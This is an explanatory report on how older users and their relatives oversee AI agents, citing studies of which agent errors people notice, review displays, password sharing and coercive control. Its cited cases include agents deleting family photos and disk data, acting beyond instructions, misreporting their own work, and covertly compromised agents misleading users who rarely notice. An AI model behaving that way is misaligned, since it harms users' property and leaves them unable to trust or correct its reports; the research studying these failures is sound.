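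The nephew's most useful rule might be never to cancel Joan's landline. No supplier would think of that rule, but he knows that her alarm depends on the landline. When she replaces the alarm, one of them will have to remember to change the rule. The rule would also work only if the dot noticed that the cheaper internet contract didn't include a landline.

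## Which agent errors people notice

When Joan's new internet contract cuts off her alarm, she has to notice that something is wrong, perhaps because the alarm company rings to say it has lost the connection. She then has to find the step that caused it, which could be the dot's choice of contract, her own approval or a mistake by the phone company, and know how to repair the damage.

People may notice an agent's error but be unable to see what caused it or repair the damage. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly reported failures of chatbots and agents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. In one, a journalist asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that controlled a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A charge like that is easy to notice, and its cause is obvious. In another, Claude Cowork was tidying a desktop when a folder holding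 about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The user could see the loss but had not been able to see which files the agent was removing. In a third, Antigravity, a Google coding agent, deleted an entire section of a disk while clearing one project's temporary files, and attempts to recover the data largely failed.

Some failures stay hidden for longer. An agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds apps, wrote a security check that let in the people it should have kept out, and the mistake ended up in more than 170 apps. Wang and colleagues could include this case only because someone eventually found it. Public records miss failures that nobody noticed, so they can't show how common those are.

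### What a user can inspect

Depending on the product, a user can watch the agent's screen as it works, read a log of its steps, read its summary or look only at the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent from Microsoft Research that offers all four. In the first of its three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company had the agent do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online cart, list a website's tuna appetizers, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

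Watching the screen helps only if the user is looking at the right moment. The aquarium's prices depend on whether the family lives in Washington state. The agent assumed they didn't, and only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Most participants wanted to do something else while the agent ran, and being able to do so is the main attraction of an agent like Joan's.

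A log lets people catch up later, but participants found this one long and repetitive. It could also be wrong. When one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order, the log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

An agent's summary of its work is quicker to read than the work itself, but it can also be wrong. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit. In about a tenth of them, the agent had misreported its actions. One user later discovered that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had.

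Many of the participants using Magentic-UI looked mainly at the result and investigated further only if something seemed unlikely. That is a sensible way to check a shopping cart, but it fails when a wrong result looks right. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them then worked out the correct saving.

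A result also doesn't show what is missing from it, such as Joan's misfiled pension letter.

### Whether a better display helps

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays on 12 employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. Each person looked at tasks the agent had finished and decided whether its answers were right. One display was a flowchart of the main steps, and another was a short written explanation with links to screenshots. The third, which the researchers called a specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that someone buying a museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

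| Display | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants often gave the same reason for accepting a wrong answer: the agent's approach looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Looking up the aquarium's prices and comparing them is also a logical plan, but a single wrong price makes the answer wrong.

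For the final study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log and highlighted the relevant parts of each screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web themselves and had about five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
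| Wrong answers missed | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper doesn't report the number of missed errors, but these figures follow from its averages. They mean that the new display didn't help people catch any more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from people accepting two correct answers that they had rejected with the ordinary log.

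The time to find an error fell by 0.65 standard deviations, and confidence in wrong answers rose by 0.85 standard deviations. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the increase in confidence is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

The display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as done, even if the agent was wrong. The researchers had prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, and they suspect that the ticks made people too confident. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

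These people all worked in technology and had used agents before, yet some still found the display hard to learn. Joan would probably find it harder. She might also conclude from a row of green ticks that the new internet contract was fine, because "cheaper than the old one" and "same speed" would both be ticked and nobody would have thought to list the alarm.

### Errors that give no warning

People are much better at noticing an error when something flags it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed an automatic check, and sometimes it had a defect that the check didn't catch. Participants readily identified the code that failed the check, but they often missed the defects it didn't catch while feeling very confident. Some ran only general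 checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

The same researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described checking in much the same way. One rarely looked closely at an agent's work as long as it seemed to be going well. Another became more careful after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Several realised only when something visibly went wrong that they had been careless.

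Programmers can write automatic tests for their code, but few such checks exist for household tasks. A shop may decline a card and an email to a nonexistent address may bounce, but an email to the wrong person is delivered normally. Even if Joan never suffers from approval fatigue, most of her dot's mistakes will give her no reason to look closer.

The most serious failures may be the hardest to notice. Mittal and colleagues began with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With an AI model's help, they found 4,367 posts that described a delegation failure and sorted the failures into 23 kinds. An agent might ignore an instruction, run for hours without progress, act without asking, or reveal private information.

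In July and August 2026, 73 experienced users of agents each read short scenarios about five of these 23 kinds of failure and rated how serious and how easy to notice each kind was. Kinds rated as more serious tended to be rated as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites). People rated bypassing a security control as most serious, at 4.2 out of 5, followed by exposing information, at 4.1. Asking for permission unnecessarily, which a user is almost certain to notice, was rated only 1.9 for seriousness.

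However, these ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody measured whether the participants would have noticed the failures. Some participants may have rated a failure as serious partly because they imagined it going unnoticed. Experience could also explain some of the correlation. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. Because people can report only the failures they noticed, hidden failures are more likely to be known from description alone, which seems to make them sound worse.

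The participants were also unlike Joan. Of the 73, 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, and only 3% were over 55. A security failure in a company's code may worry them more than a misfiled letter would. The general pattern is still believable, because users have little chance to object to harmful things an agent does out of sight. But the figure of −0.61 may not hold for household tasks.

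### What people new to agents noticed

An earlier study, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026; first released in 2025), is closer to Joan's situation. In it, 31 people who had never used an agent tried Operator and Manus, another general-purpose agent, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The researchers had chosen tasks the agents could do, and participants mostly succeeded and were impressed.

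Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, for example when a website blocked the agent because it looked like a bot. Operator generally froze when this happened and showed no error message, and many people didn't realise anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One participant said, "I didn't realize it was failing", and thought the cause might be their own ignorance. Some of the HomeNet families also blamed themselves for software bugs in the 1990s.

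Participants got little help from the logs, which they found hard to follow because the important steps looked like all the others. When a result was poor, several thought it would be quicker to start again than to get the agent to correct it. Restarting can fix a set of slides without anyone finding the faulty step, but it doesn't cancel a purchase the agent has already made.

Some of this is out of date. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT's agent mode, and newer products such as Gemini Spark show each task's progress in a separate panel. The mix of complaints on Reddit has also changed. In the posts that Mittal and colleagues studied, the share of failures in which an agent ignored its instructions or strayed from a plan fell from 31% to 21% in 18 months. Failures in which an agent kept running without progress, used too many resources or stopped too early made up a growing share.

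These are shares of complaints, so they don't show that agents fail less often overall. The researchers suggest that people gave agents larger jobs as the agents got better at following instructions. Longer jobs have more steps that nobody watches. Nobody seems to have done a comparable study yet of new users with dots, Muse or Spark.

### When an agent or a website misleads the user

Errors are even harder to notice when someone is trying to hide them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks, which included choosing a job candidate, answering email and booking travel. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

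With only a general notice at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% could correctly explain what was wrong. A reminder beside every reply raised the share who noticed something to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. The paper describes 8.6% as a share of participants, but it also counts 85 of the 303 as having noticed an attack, so these figures may be shares of tasks. Detection was poor either way, but the comparison between warnings is less certain because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes.

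The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real product could use it only if software had already detected the problem. It worked best where people could easily check the output. In a web search task, the share of people who noticed something rose from about 10% to 50%. For email and travel tasks, which are typical for a personal agent, it reached only 15%. Some people who missed the deception found the warnings reassuring, and one said that an alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

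About three-quarters of the participants had felt sure they could spot problems, but they did no better than the rest. IT professionals noticed slightly less than other people under all three kinds of warning, though the differences were small.

Li and colleagues also found that people noticed somewhat more attacks in tasks whose consequences they thought were more serious. Both this and the Reddit study's seemingly contradictory finding can be true, because people may look harder when a task matters, while a serious failure can still leave little for them to see. The effect was weak, and people noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in the task they considered most serious, which involved a medical report.

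Sometimes the agent is working normally and the website is the problem. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 web pages with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box to share the user's data or an extra item in the shopping cart. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip it if they disagreed.

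People supervising the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its detailed results show that people supervising the agent did better in ten, the same in four and worse in two. The gain was large on the page with the ticked box, where 33% of those working alone avoided the manipulation, compared with 80% of those supervising Operator.

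Yet participants were slightly less likely to notice the manipulation when supervising Operator. They reported noticing nothing in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone, a small difference for a study of 22 people. Several had looked only at the item Operator selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Participants were still safer when supervising, partly because they tended to stop the task whenever Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Operator also avoided some traps itself and paused to ask about others.

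So a user can prevent harm without understanding the danger. Joan could follow the same policy and stop her dot whenever it surprises her. Her dot would complete fewer tasks, and the policy would work only while she was watching.

### What the user knows and what a helper can add

Working alone, 70% of the participants in Tang and colleagues' study dealt with the extra item in the cart. They didn't need to know anything about manipulative design. One said they would have removed it because they had meant to buy one, not two.

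It is hard for anyone else to know exactly what the user wanted. If Joan asks for the hotel she stayed at last year and the dot books another hotel in the same chain, the confirmation will look fine to her nephew. He may also see nothing wrong with a jigsaw for her great-niece, while Joan knows the girl already has that one.

A user may not know exactly what she wants until she sees the agent choose something else. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent they could interrupt. People stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck or couldn't handle a complicated page, but also when they had preferences they hadn't mentioned. Someone who had asked for toothpaste, for instance, might think to name a brand only after seeing the agent go for a different one. A helper writing the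 instructions beforehand couldn't have included a preference the user hadn't yet thought of.

This works best when people watch. One group in the study let the agent finish most tasks without intervening. Joan's dot runs in the background, so she is more likely to notice the toothpaste when it arrives than while the dot is working.

A relative usually hears about a fault after the user has seen it. This was true of home computers and is no less likely with agents. If Joan rings her nephew because the alarm has stopped working, she has already noticed the fault. He can help her find the cause by comparing the dot's log with the contract and the emails the dot sent. He can then stop the dot from making further changes and work out what to do about the phone line.

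A nephew's technical skill may help less with detecting errors. The IT professionals in the experiment by Li and colleagues had no advantage, although they were checking their own work with an agent, not a relative's. A nephew who went through Joan's account might find things she would never look for, such as an app she didn't mean to connect. No study seems to have tested how often relatives find such faults.

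He would also learn more by asking specific questions than by asking whether the dot is working. When Mittal and colleagues asked their experienced users to recall a failure, only about half described a specific one. The scenarios then reminded people of many more. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 said they had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it before. Asking "Has it ever bought the wrong size?" may remind Joan of something she noticed in the spring and forgot.

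How a mistake can be fixed depends on what the agent changed. After an agent went beyond its task, one programmer in the survey listed every change it had made, restored the earlier version and did the job by hand. Joan's nephew can't undo a phone contract that way. He can find the cancellation deadline and tell her what to say, but the company may insist on speaking to the account holder.

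## What changes when a helper acts for the user

If the phone company will speak only to the account holder, the quickest way for Joan's nephew to sort out her contract may be to log in as Joan. He could also log in to her dot as Joan and change its rules himself instead of explaining them to her over the phone. That would save them both an afternoon, but it would also let him read her email and spend her money, and the companies would think he was Joan.

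### From encouragement to doing the task

Help with technology often drifts towards this point. Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira (2026), in *Technology Caregiving*, sort it by purpose:

- Motivational support makes someone willing to try, as when a daughter encourages her father to make a video call.
- Instructional support teaches something new to the person.
- Remedial support deals with a familiar activity that has broken or changed.
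- Delegation passes an activity, or part of one, to somebody else.

Joan's nephew could persuade her to try a dot, show her how to answer a permission prompt, get things working again after an update, and end up answering the prompts himself. A user can also delegate only some tasks. A son might do all his mother's online banking while she uses social media on her own.

The framework also covers who helps, at what stage of use, and whether the help is planned or spontaneous, in person or remote. Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira call this help technology caregiving because they think it is more like care than IT support. A help desk closes the ticket once a problem is fixed, but a relative will probably hear about the next one too.

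They then reviewed research since 2015 on how older adults get help with everyday digital activities such as banking, shopping and video calls. Of 3,381 records, 36 articles met their criteria. Delegation appeared in 27 of them, teaching in 25, repair in 22 and encouragement in 13. In 34 articles, at least some of the help went to people who already used the technology routinely. These figures count what researchers reported, mostly in small interview studies, so they don't measure how often relatives take over a task, but they suggest that taking over is an ordinary part of helping.

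The helper often decides when to take over. In several of the studies, relatives who were short of time or patience stopped teaching and did the job themselves, though the older person may have wanted a lesson.

### The burden on both sides

Nineteen of the 36 articles described helping as work. Eleven reported that helpers found it a burden, and three that they found it rewarding. One adult child had two jobs and two children, and also cared for their father. Another's mother kept messaging them during meetings to ask how to do things. Some of the work went unseen by the person being helped. One daughter checked the articles her father reposted to the family chat every day, and sometimes read research papers so that he would trust her.

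Asking for help was unpleasant too. Twenty-two articles reported older people feeling ashamed, anxious or like a nuisance, and only four reported positive feelings such as gratitude or pride. One person expected their son to lose patience and shout if they repeated a question. Others stopped asking, or gave up on the function they had wanted to use.

Professionals can argue that this isn't their job, and their employers can find more staff. One hospital in China hired temporary nurses to guide older patients through its digital services. A relative often has nobody to pass the work to. Devon Fields Consulting's *Hidden Heroes* (2026) reports a survey of 849 people in the UK who had helped someone with banking or money in the past year. In this sample, which wasn't nationally representative, 62% were the only person currently helping. About two-thirds spent up to two hours a month on it, and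 10% spent more than ten.

Helpers also have to repeat some of their work, because updates undo some of what people have learned. One worker in an assisted-living facility described opening residents' apps, seeing what had changed and explaining it to them. Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira point out that in ordinary care, the need usually changes because the person does. The need for help with technology can return when a company redesigns a screen. Agents are changing faster than banking apps, so what Joan's nephew teaches her about permission levels at Christmas may be wrong by the summer.

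### Whether help makes people dependent

*Investigating the multifaceted role of warm experts* (Korpela, Pajula and Hänninen, 2024) analysed interviews with 21 Finns aged 65 and over about how they had learned digital skills. It found that help from family and friends could support or hinder their independence. Help can hinder when it is rushed, according to the University of Jyväskylä's *Older adults learn digital skills better from peers* (2025), which summarises Korpela's doctoral research. Family members often help in a hurry, with one person doing the task while the other watches and doesn't learn to do it.

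Korpela found that tutoring by other older people worked better, though this evidence also comes from interviews rather than tests of skill. *Warm Experts As Catalysts for Digital Inclusion* (Arias Astray, Alonso Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a larger review of 135 publications, also lists dependency among the problems with informal help, but concludes that such help is vital to older people's use of technology.

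Helpers describe the same situation differently. Hänninen and colleagues used reports by 22 Finnish university students, who observed and interviewed their own families in 2014 and 2015. One student's 85-year-old grandfather had been keen on new technology until it changed too much for him to follow, and one of his grandsons now paid his bills. A 78-year-old grandmother had made Skype calls by herself until she had heart surgery, and afterwards felt she couldn't remember how.

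In these accounts, people lose the skill before anyone starts helping, so blaming the grandson for his grandfather's dependence would be unfair. But the students and their siblings were mostly the family's helpers, and they may not have noticed when their impatience discouraged someone. Both explanations could be true of the same family.

*Warm experts among us*, a conceptual paper from 2025, considers the helper and the user together and looks at difficulties that come from their relationship. Much of the evidence fits that approach. A mother who is afraid of looking stupid doesn't say that she missed a step. Her son may feel too guilty to refuse her and too busy to explain the step properly, so he takes the phone and does it for her.

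In the UK survey, 44% of helpers worried that the person they helped might struggle to manage their money without them. Joan could become similarly dependent on her nephew if he answered all her dot's prompts and she never learned to pause it.

### When someone would rather not learn

Joan may not want to learn. Many people pay an accountant without feeling they should understand tax law. Hänninen and colleagues found older people who had no interest in using digital technology, and others who used it only together with a relative. One grandfather had never joined social media, but he got the contact he wanted with his family by sending short messages through his wife's Facebook account.

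People can also value help for its own sake. Some older people in the studies that Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira reviewed were half pleased when something broke, because their children came to visit. In a trial of a support tool, one person said she found the system useful but missed her daughter's explanations.

This reply seems right, though incomplete, and it is especially strong for agents. Joan bought a dot so that she wouldn't have to sort her own email, so it would be strange to insist on principle that she sort out the dot's settings. She does need to have chosen the arrangement with her nephew, to know roughly what he does in her name, and to be able to end it.

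Knowing what the user has chosen is difficult. Someone who has been shouted at for asking twice may well say she would rather leave it all to her son. A user's wishes may also differ from one job to another. Joan might be glad never to see the permission levels again but still want to approve every purchase herself, so her nephew would have to ask her about each job.

### Borrowed passwords

Many helpers act through the other person's login. Foong, Zakaria and colleagues (2025) surveyed 657 US adults between December 2022 and February 2023 for *The Prevalence and Predictors of Digital Proxy Behavior in the United States*. About 49% had at some time helped another adult with online financial or medical accounts. Of these helpers, 46% had done so informally in at least one of the two areas, without a joint account, caregiver account or login of their own. About 10% of the whole sample had known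 the owner's username and password, and about 7% had used the account when the owner wasn't there.

The survey asked whether people had ever done this, so fewer would be doing it at any one time. Helpers usually said they stepped in because the owner didn't know the app, thought the task was hard or found the app badly designed. They mentioned physical and mental limitations less often. Better design might remove some of the need to share passwords.

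Studies in other countries found the same habit. *Unofficial Proxies* (Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers, 2022) surveyed 42 Canadians who helped older adults with banking. According to Foong and colleagues, 59% of them knew the older person's login details, and only 28% had formal access. *Beyond the 'Unofficial Proxy'* (2025) repeated the study in the UK and found unofficial access too. In the Devon Fields Consulting survey, 26% of helpers said the other person shared passwords or security codes with them, and 17% logged in for that person on their own device.

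The owner first loses privacy, because a password usually gives the helper access to the whole account. One Canadian gave the example of a man who needs help with a bank transfer but can't ask his daughter to log in and make it, because she would see his gambling losses.

Consent also becomes vague. Joan might give her nephew her password to pay one bill without either of them saying whether he may use it again in March. In *Social Media by Proxy*, Webster and Ryan (2023) studied people who ran or helped to run someone else's social media account and found that they didn't always define the role clearly. The bank can't tell what Joan agreed to, since it sees only a correct password. Honest helpers are at risk too. Some in the UK survey feared they would be blamed if money went missing, and they may have broken the bank's terms by logging in.

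Some helpers steal. Foong and colleagues cite the National Elder Mistreatment Study, in which 5.2% of older Americans had experienced financial abuse by a family member in the previous year. That figure covers every method of financial abuse, and nobody has shown how much of it involved a shared password. But a shared password makes theft easier to hide, because the account's records don't distinguish the thief from the owner.

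People often know all this and share their passwords anyway. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute's *Forced to share PINs, left open to fraud!* (2025) reports that one in five people with mental health problems had shared a PIN or bank details to get help with money. The charity's full report, *If I Needed Someone* (2025), explains that people can be aware of the risks but see the workaround as necessary to get support. A carer in the British study of older adults similarly said that logging in with someone's password was open to abuse but also gave carers "face-saving, time-efficient solutions for the older people we love". Telling such people never to share a password is unlikely to work unless they have another way to get help.

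### One person in charge of the household's devices

In a smart home, the helper may live in the same house as the people they help. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) summarises a study by Geeng and Roesner of what they call the "smart home driver", the person who takes charge of the connected lights, locks and cameras. Drivers were usually men and were more interested in the devices than the rest of the household, who relied on them to make changes. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) describes other research in which the person in charge tried to accommodate the "passenger" users but put their own needs ahead of the passengers' needs.

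*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026) notes that whoever installs a device generally sets the terms of its use. In most homes this leads at worst to minor arguments, such as over the thermostat, but in an abusive relationship those terms become a means of control. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) defines coercive control as a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rule-setting, and reports that abusers increasingly exercise it through phones and online accounts.

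Victims of intimate partner violence (IPV) may not be able to tell what a smart home device is doing or who can see its data. Erasing the device's history makes this worse, and according to *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020), abusers do it so that their partners doubt their own memory.

Removing the abuser's access can be difficult too. The same paper cites a test of 19 popular smart home devices, 16 of which had trouble blocking a person who had once had permission, even after the owner changed the password or withdrew that person's access. The test is at least six years old and manufacturers may have fixed some of the faults, but it is a good reason to check that a removed user no longer has access.

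Abusive partners can also be warm experts, and can use what they know about someone's routines, friends and worries to control her.

### What a helper could see through an agent

No study seems to have looked at relatives or partners who run someone else's AI agent, so the following is inference from banking and smart homes.

A helper with Joan's bank password can see her spending. Her dot may be connected to her email, calendar and shopping accounts, so anyone who logs in to it could learn whom she writes to, what she buys and where she will be on Thursday. Connecting her phone's location or bank account would reveal more. If Joan has been emailing a solicitor about leaving her house to a charity, her nephew could come across the emails while fixing a rule about newsletters.

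An agent could also save a controlling partner the time he now spends reading the other person's messages. It could summarise them every morning, send replies and forward letters. If two people use one login, the agent's log may show that it forwarded a letter but not who told it to. A standing rule would keep working while the partner was out, and even after he had moved out.

An agent's log could also help a victim, because it might show that somebody had asked for her messages. This would only work if she can find the log and the other person cannot delete it.

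Some precautions are simple. The nephew can sit beside Joan while she types her own password on her own computer, which is how 49% of the UK helpers said they gave access. He can leave out any account the dot doesn't need. If he has been using her login, she should afterwards change the password, sign out his devices, check the list of connected apps and read the standing rules.

Someone who is afraid of a partner should be more careful, because if she suddenly cut off his access, he would know she had found it. A specialist domestic abuse service is a better source of advice on this than a chatbot. *Same violence, different answer* cites an expert review of four AI models' answers about abuse through technology, in which 60% of the answers lacked critical safety warnings.

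### Giving the helper a limited role

A helper with his own login and a short list of powers wouldn't need to pretend to be Joan. Banks have tried several versions of this arrangement.

The best-known formal arrangement is a power of attorney, a legal document that lets one person act for another. In the UK survey, 19% of helpers had a lasting power of attorney, which can continue after the person loses the ability to decide. A power of attorney takes time to set up and can hand over more control than the person wants to give. It also doesn't stop password sharing. Of all helpers, 26% used the other person's passwords or codes. The share was 19% among those with no formal authority and higher among those with a lasting power of attorney. Devon Fields Consulting thinks this shows that attorneys lack proper digital access, and several attorneys asked for an app that recognised their role. Another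 possible reason is that attorneys help people who can do less for themselves.

Lighter arrangements are harder to find. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute checked 18 leading UK current account providers, and Big Issue reports what it found:

| Arrangement | What the helper can do | Providers offering it |
|---|---|---|
| Carers' card | Buy essentials for the account holder | 7 of 18 |
| Third-party notifications | Receive alerts about the account, with permission | 3 of 18 |
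| Partial access | Use the account with some payments blocked or limited | 1 of 18 |

Lees, a researcher at the institute, wants the government to coordinate a voluntary agreement so that banks offer such tools as standard. One person compared getting support now to organising a funeral. In the US, some banks and credit unions let customers name a trusted contact whom the bank can call in an emergency, according to Generations, a magazine about ageing.

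OpenAI uses the same name for a ChatGPT feature, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects that the user may have discussed self-harm in a seriously worrying way, and trained reviewers then agree, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason but leaves out the conversation. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

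This covers only self-harm. It wouldn't alert Joan's nephew that her dot was about to pay a fraudster. But the same design could work for agents, since he could find out that something was wrong without reading her email. It would need to be faster for payments, because OpenAI aims to review each case in under an hour and a payment request can expire in minutes.

An alert still leaves the decision to Joan. With joint approval, both Joan and the nephew would have to agree before the dot made a large payment or permanently deleted anything. That might catch some serious mistakes, but the nephew would gain a veto over her money, and each might assume the other had checked. Joint approval would make sense only for rare, high-stakes actions, and only if Joan could overrule him.

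Parental controls go further by letting one person supervise another's account. OpenAI lets parents link to a teenager's account and receive alerts about acute distress. Such controls may suit a 14-year-old, but Joan is responsible for herself. Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira also note that older people often reject products designed for "the elderly".

These roles have had little testing. In *Proxy Accounts and Behavioural Nudges*, Havens and Latulipe (2024) built a realistic prototype of a bank account with a separate login for the helper and prompts to encourage proper behaviour, then asked 21 people to think aloud as they used it. People liked the controls and felt that the account made the helper's role legitimate, and some of the prompts seemed promising. A short session with a prototype can't show whether a dishonest helper would behave any better, or whether families would go back to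 sharing passwords once the novelty wore off.

The closest precedent for an agent's permission prompts may be a 2019 study covered in Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira's review. In that study, 34 people aged 50 and over delegated decisions about phone app permissions to 34 helpers aged 18 to 40. Phone permissions mostly concern what an app may use, such as the camera, whereas an agent's prompts concern particular purchases and messages, which are harder for a helper to judge.

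For Joan, a sensible role might let her nephew see her dot's settings and pause it, but not read her email or spend her money. A badly timed pause could delay a bill payment, but she could restart the dot herself. The role wouldn't protect someone whose partner had pressured her into making him her helper. Regular private reminders of who has access, with an easy way to revoke it, would help a little, but only if he can't read the reminders too.

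## What AI helpers and suppliers can take over

A chatbot can do some of the explaining that a relative would do, and the supplier can do some of the checking. If Joan forgets what "Always allow" means while her nephew is at work, she can ask ChatGPT. If her dot is about to do something harmful, OpenAI's software may stop it before she knows about it.

### Asking a chatbot for technical help

A chatbot has a lot to offer someone with no capable relative. Joan already pays for one, it is available at any hour, and she can ask it the same question five times without annoying anyone. Earlier technology made people find the right menu first. *Generative AI in aging societies* points out that people who struggle with search engines or official language can now start with a question in their own words, and get help understanding a letter or comparing options.

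A chatbot can also supply general knowledge that many relatives lack. Before changing her internet contract, Joan could ask it what might stop working. A good answer would mention medical alarms that use the phone line, even if she hasn't mentioned hers. Her nephew knows she has the alarm but may not realise that a cheaper contract could cut it off.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people ask AI instead of a relative for technical help. In *Perspectives of French community-dwelling older adults on the use of digital services*, an interview study, 94% of participants sought help from other people, and some also used tutorials or chatbots. Some older people have long managed without a helper. Chattopadhyay and Mubashshira quote a 72-year-old Dutchman who said he could usually solve a problem by looking it up on the internet. A chatbot would probably work well for someone like him, but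 people who can already solve most problems themselves have the least need for help.

Others need a relative to help them use the AI. *Dialoguing with algorithms* reports interviews with older patients who used generative AI for health decisions. Adult children were their main source of help with it. One patient's son always took the phone, did the search and reported the answer. Another's granddaughter grew impatient and offered to look things up herself, so the patient practised in secret. These patients were asking about illnesses rather than software, but using a chatbot is about as hard for either.

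AI can also increase the number of people able to help. Cheng's *What is OpenClaw* describes Da Tan (a pseudonym), who had worked in media about cryptocurrency and similar technology. He learned to install OpenClaw through Claude, and the installation took him a few hours. Members of his paid online community kept calling him over the Lunar New Year holiday, partly to discuss OpenClaw. Cheng doesn't say that he installed it for any of them, but they could ask him about it. Joan's nephew could also learn from AI before his Christmas visit.

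A helper who has just learned the steps may not know what is missing, though. One person in Cheng's article paid 800 yuan ($116) for a home installation that supposedly included some common skills. The skills couldn't do any real work because the installer hadn't entered the access keys they needed.

### Turning a vague complaint into a clear question

People can get help from a chatbot or a relative only if they can describe what is wrong. For *Helping the Helper*, Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) collected 57 questions about phones and tablets that came up in the everyday lives of 27 people aged 60 to 87 over up to eight weeks. At first the researchers received few questions, because participants tended to ask their families and wrote in only if the problem remained.

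Twenty-four of the questions left out essential information, most often the device or app involved. Only nine came with a screenshot. Some people used their own terms, such as "power going off" for a locked phone. One woman said her phone had "blown up so huge I can't move it".

The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to improve the questions. It asked up to three follow-up questions, rewrote the original as something a person could type into Google, and suggested one solution. They tested this on 48 questions that somebody had already managed to answer, and took the replies to the follow-up questions from the original conversations. Experts then judged the solutions:

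| Question | Where the solution came from | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Google | 35.4% | 2.1% | 62.5% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Google | 68.8% | 22.9% | 8.3% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 68.8% | 14.6% | 16.7% |

The improvement came from the better question, since an ordinary search using GPT-4o's rewritten version found a correct solution as often as the model did and was wrong half as often. Part of the gain must have come from the follow-up questions, which added facts missing from the original. In the test, those facts came from conversations with a human helper, and a confused person on their own might not have been able to supply them.

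The researchers told GPT-4o to offer a solution only if it was at least 90% confident. It answered that it didn't know in three cases. Eight of its 48 answers counted as incorrect, probably including those three, so it seems to have confidently given about five wrong solutions, which a person at home would have no easy way to identify.

Rewriting questions also helped human helpers. Forty-eight adults aged 19 to 47 said they understood 94% of the rewritten questions, compared with 66% of the originals. However, Sharifi and colleagues included only the rewrites that experts had judged correct, about two-thirds of the total, and did not test whether participants had understood the questions.

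Another 34 people, aged 63 to 91, read some of GPT-4o's correct solutions. In 82% of cases they said they could follow the steps, and in another 13% they said "maybe", but nobody had to carry the steps out. People who were better with mobile devices felt more able to follow the solutions, so this kind of help may again work best for people who already need little help.

GPT-4o is an old model now, and the tests ran from December 2024 to March 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, as the researchers expected. The researchers' most useful idea for Joan may be to have a chatbot prepare her question for her nephew. He can't learn much from "The dot's gone funny with the post", but he might be able to solve the problem on his lunch break if her message listed the missing letter, the date and the dot's rules for newsletters.

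### Where a chatbot's advice falls short

A chatbot's advice depends on what Joan tells it. If she shows it the dot's summary of her new internet contract without mentioning the alarm, ChatGPT may well tell her the deal is good.

A second opinion may also repeat the first mistake, such as misreading a clause in the contract. ChatGPT and dots come from the same company and may run on the same AI model or closely related ones. A chatbot from another company might be a better check, though no study seems to have tested this for household tasks.

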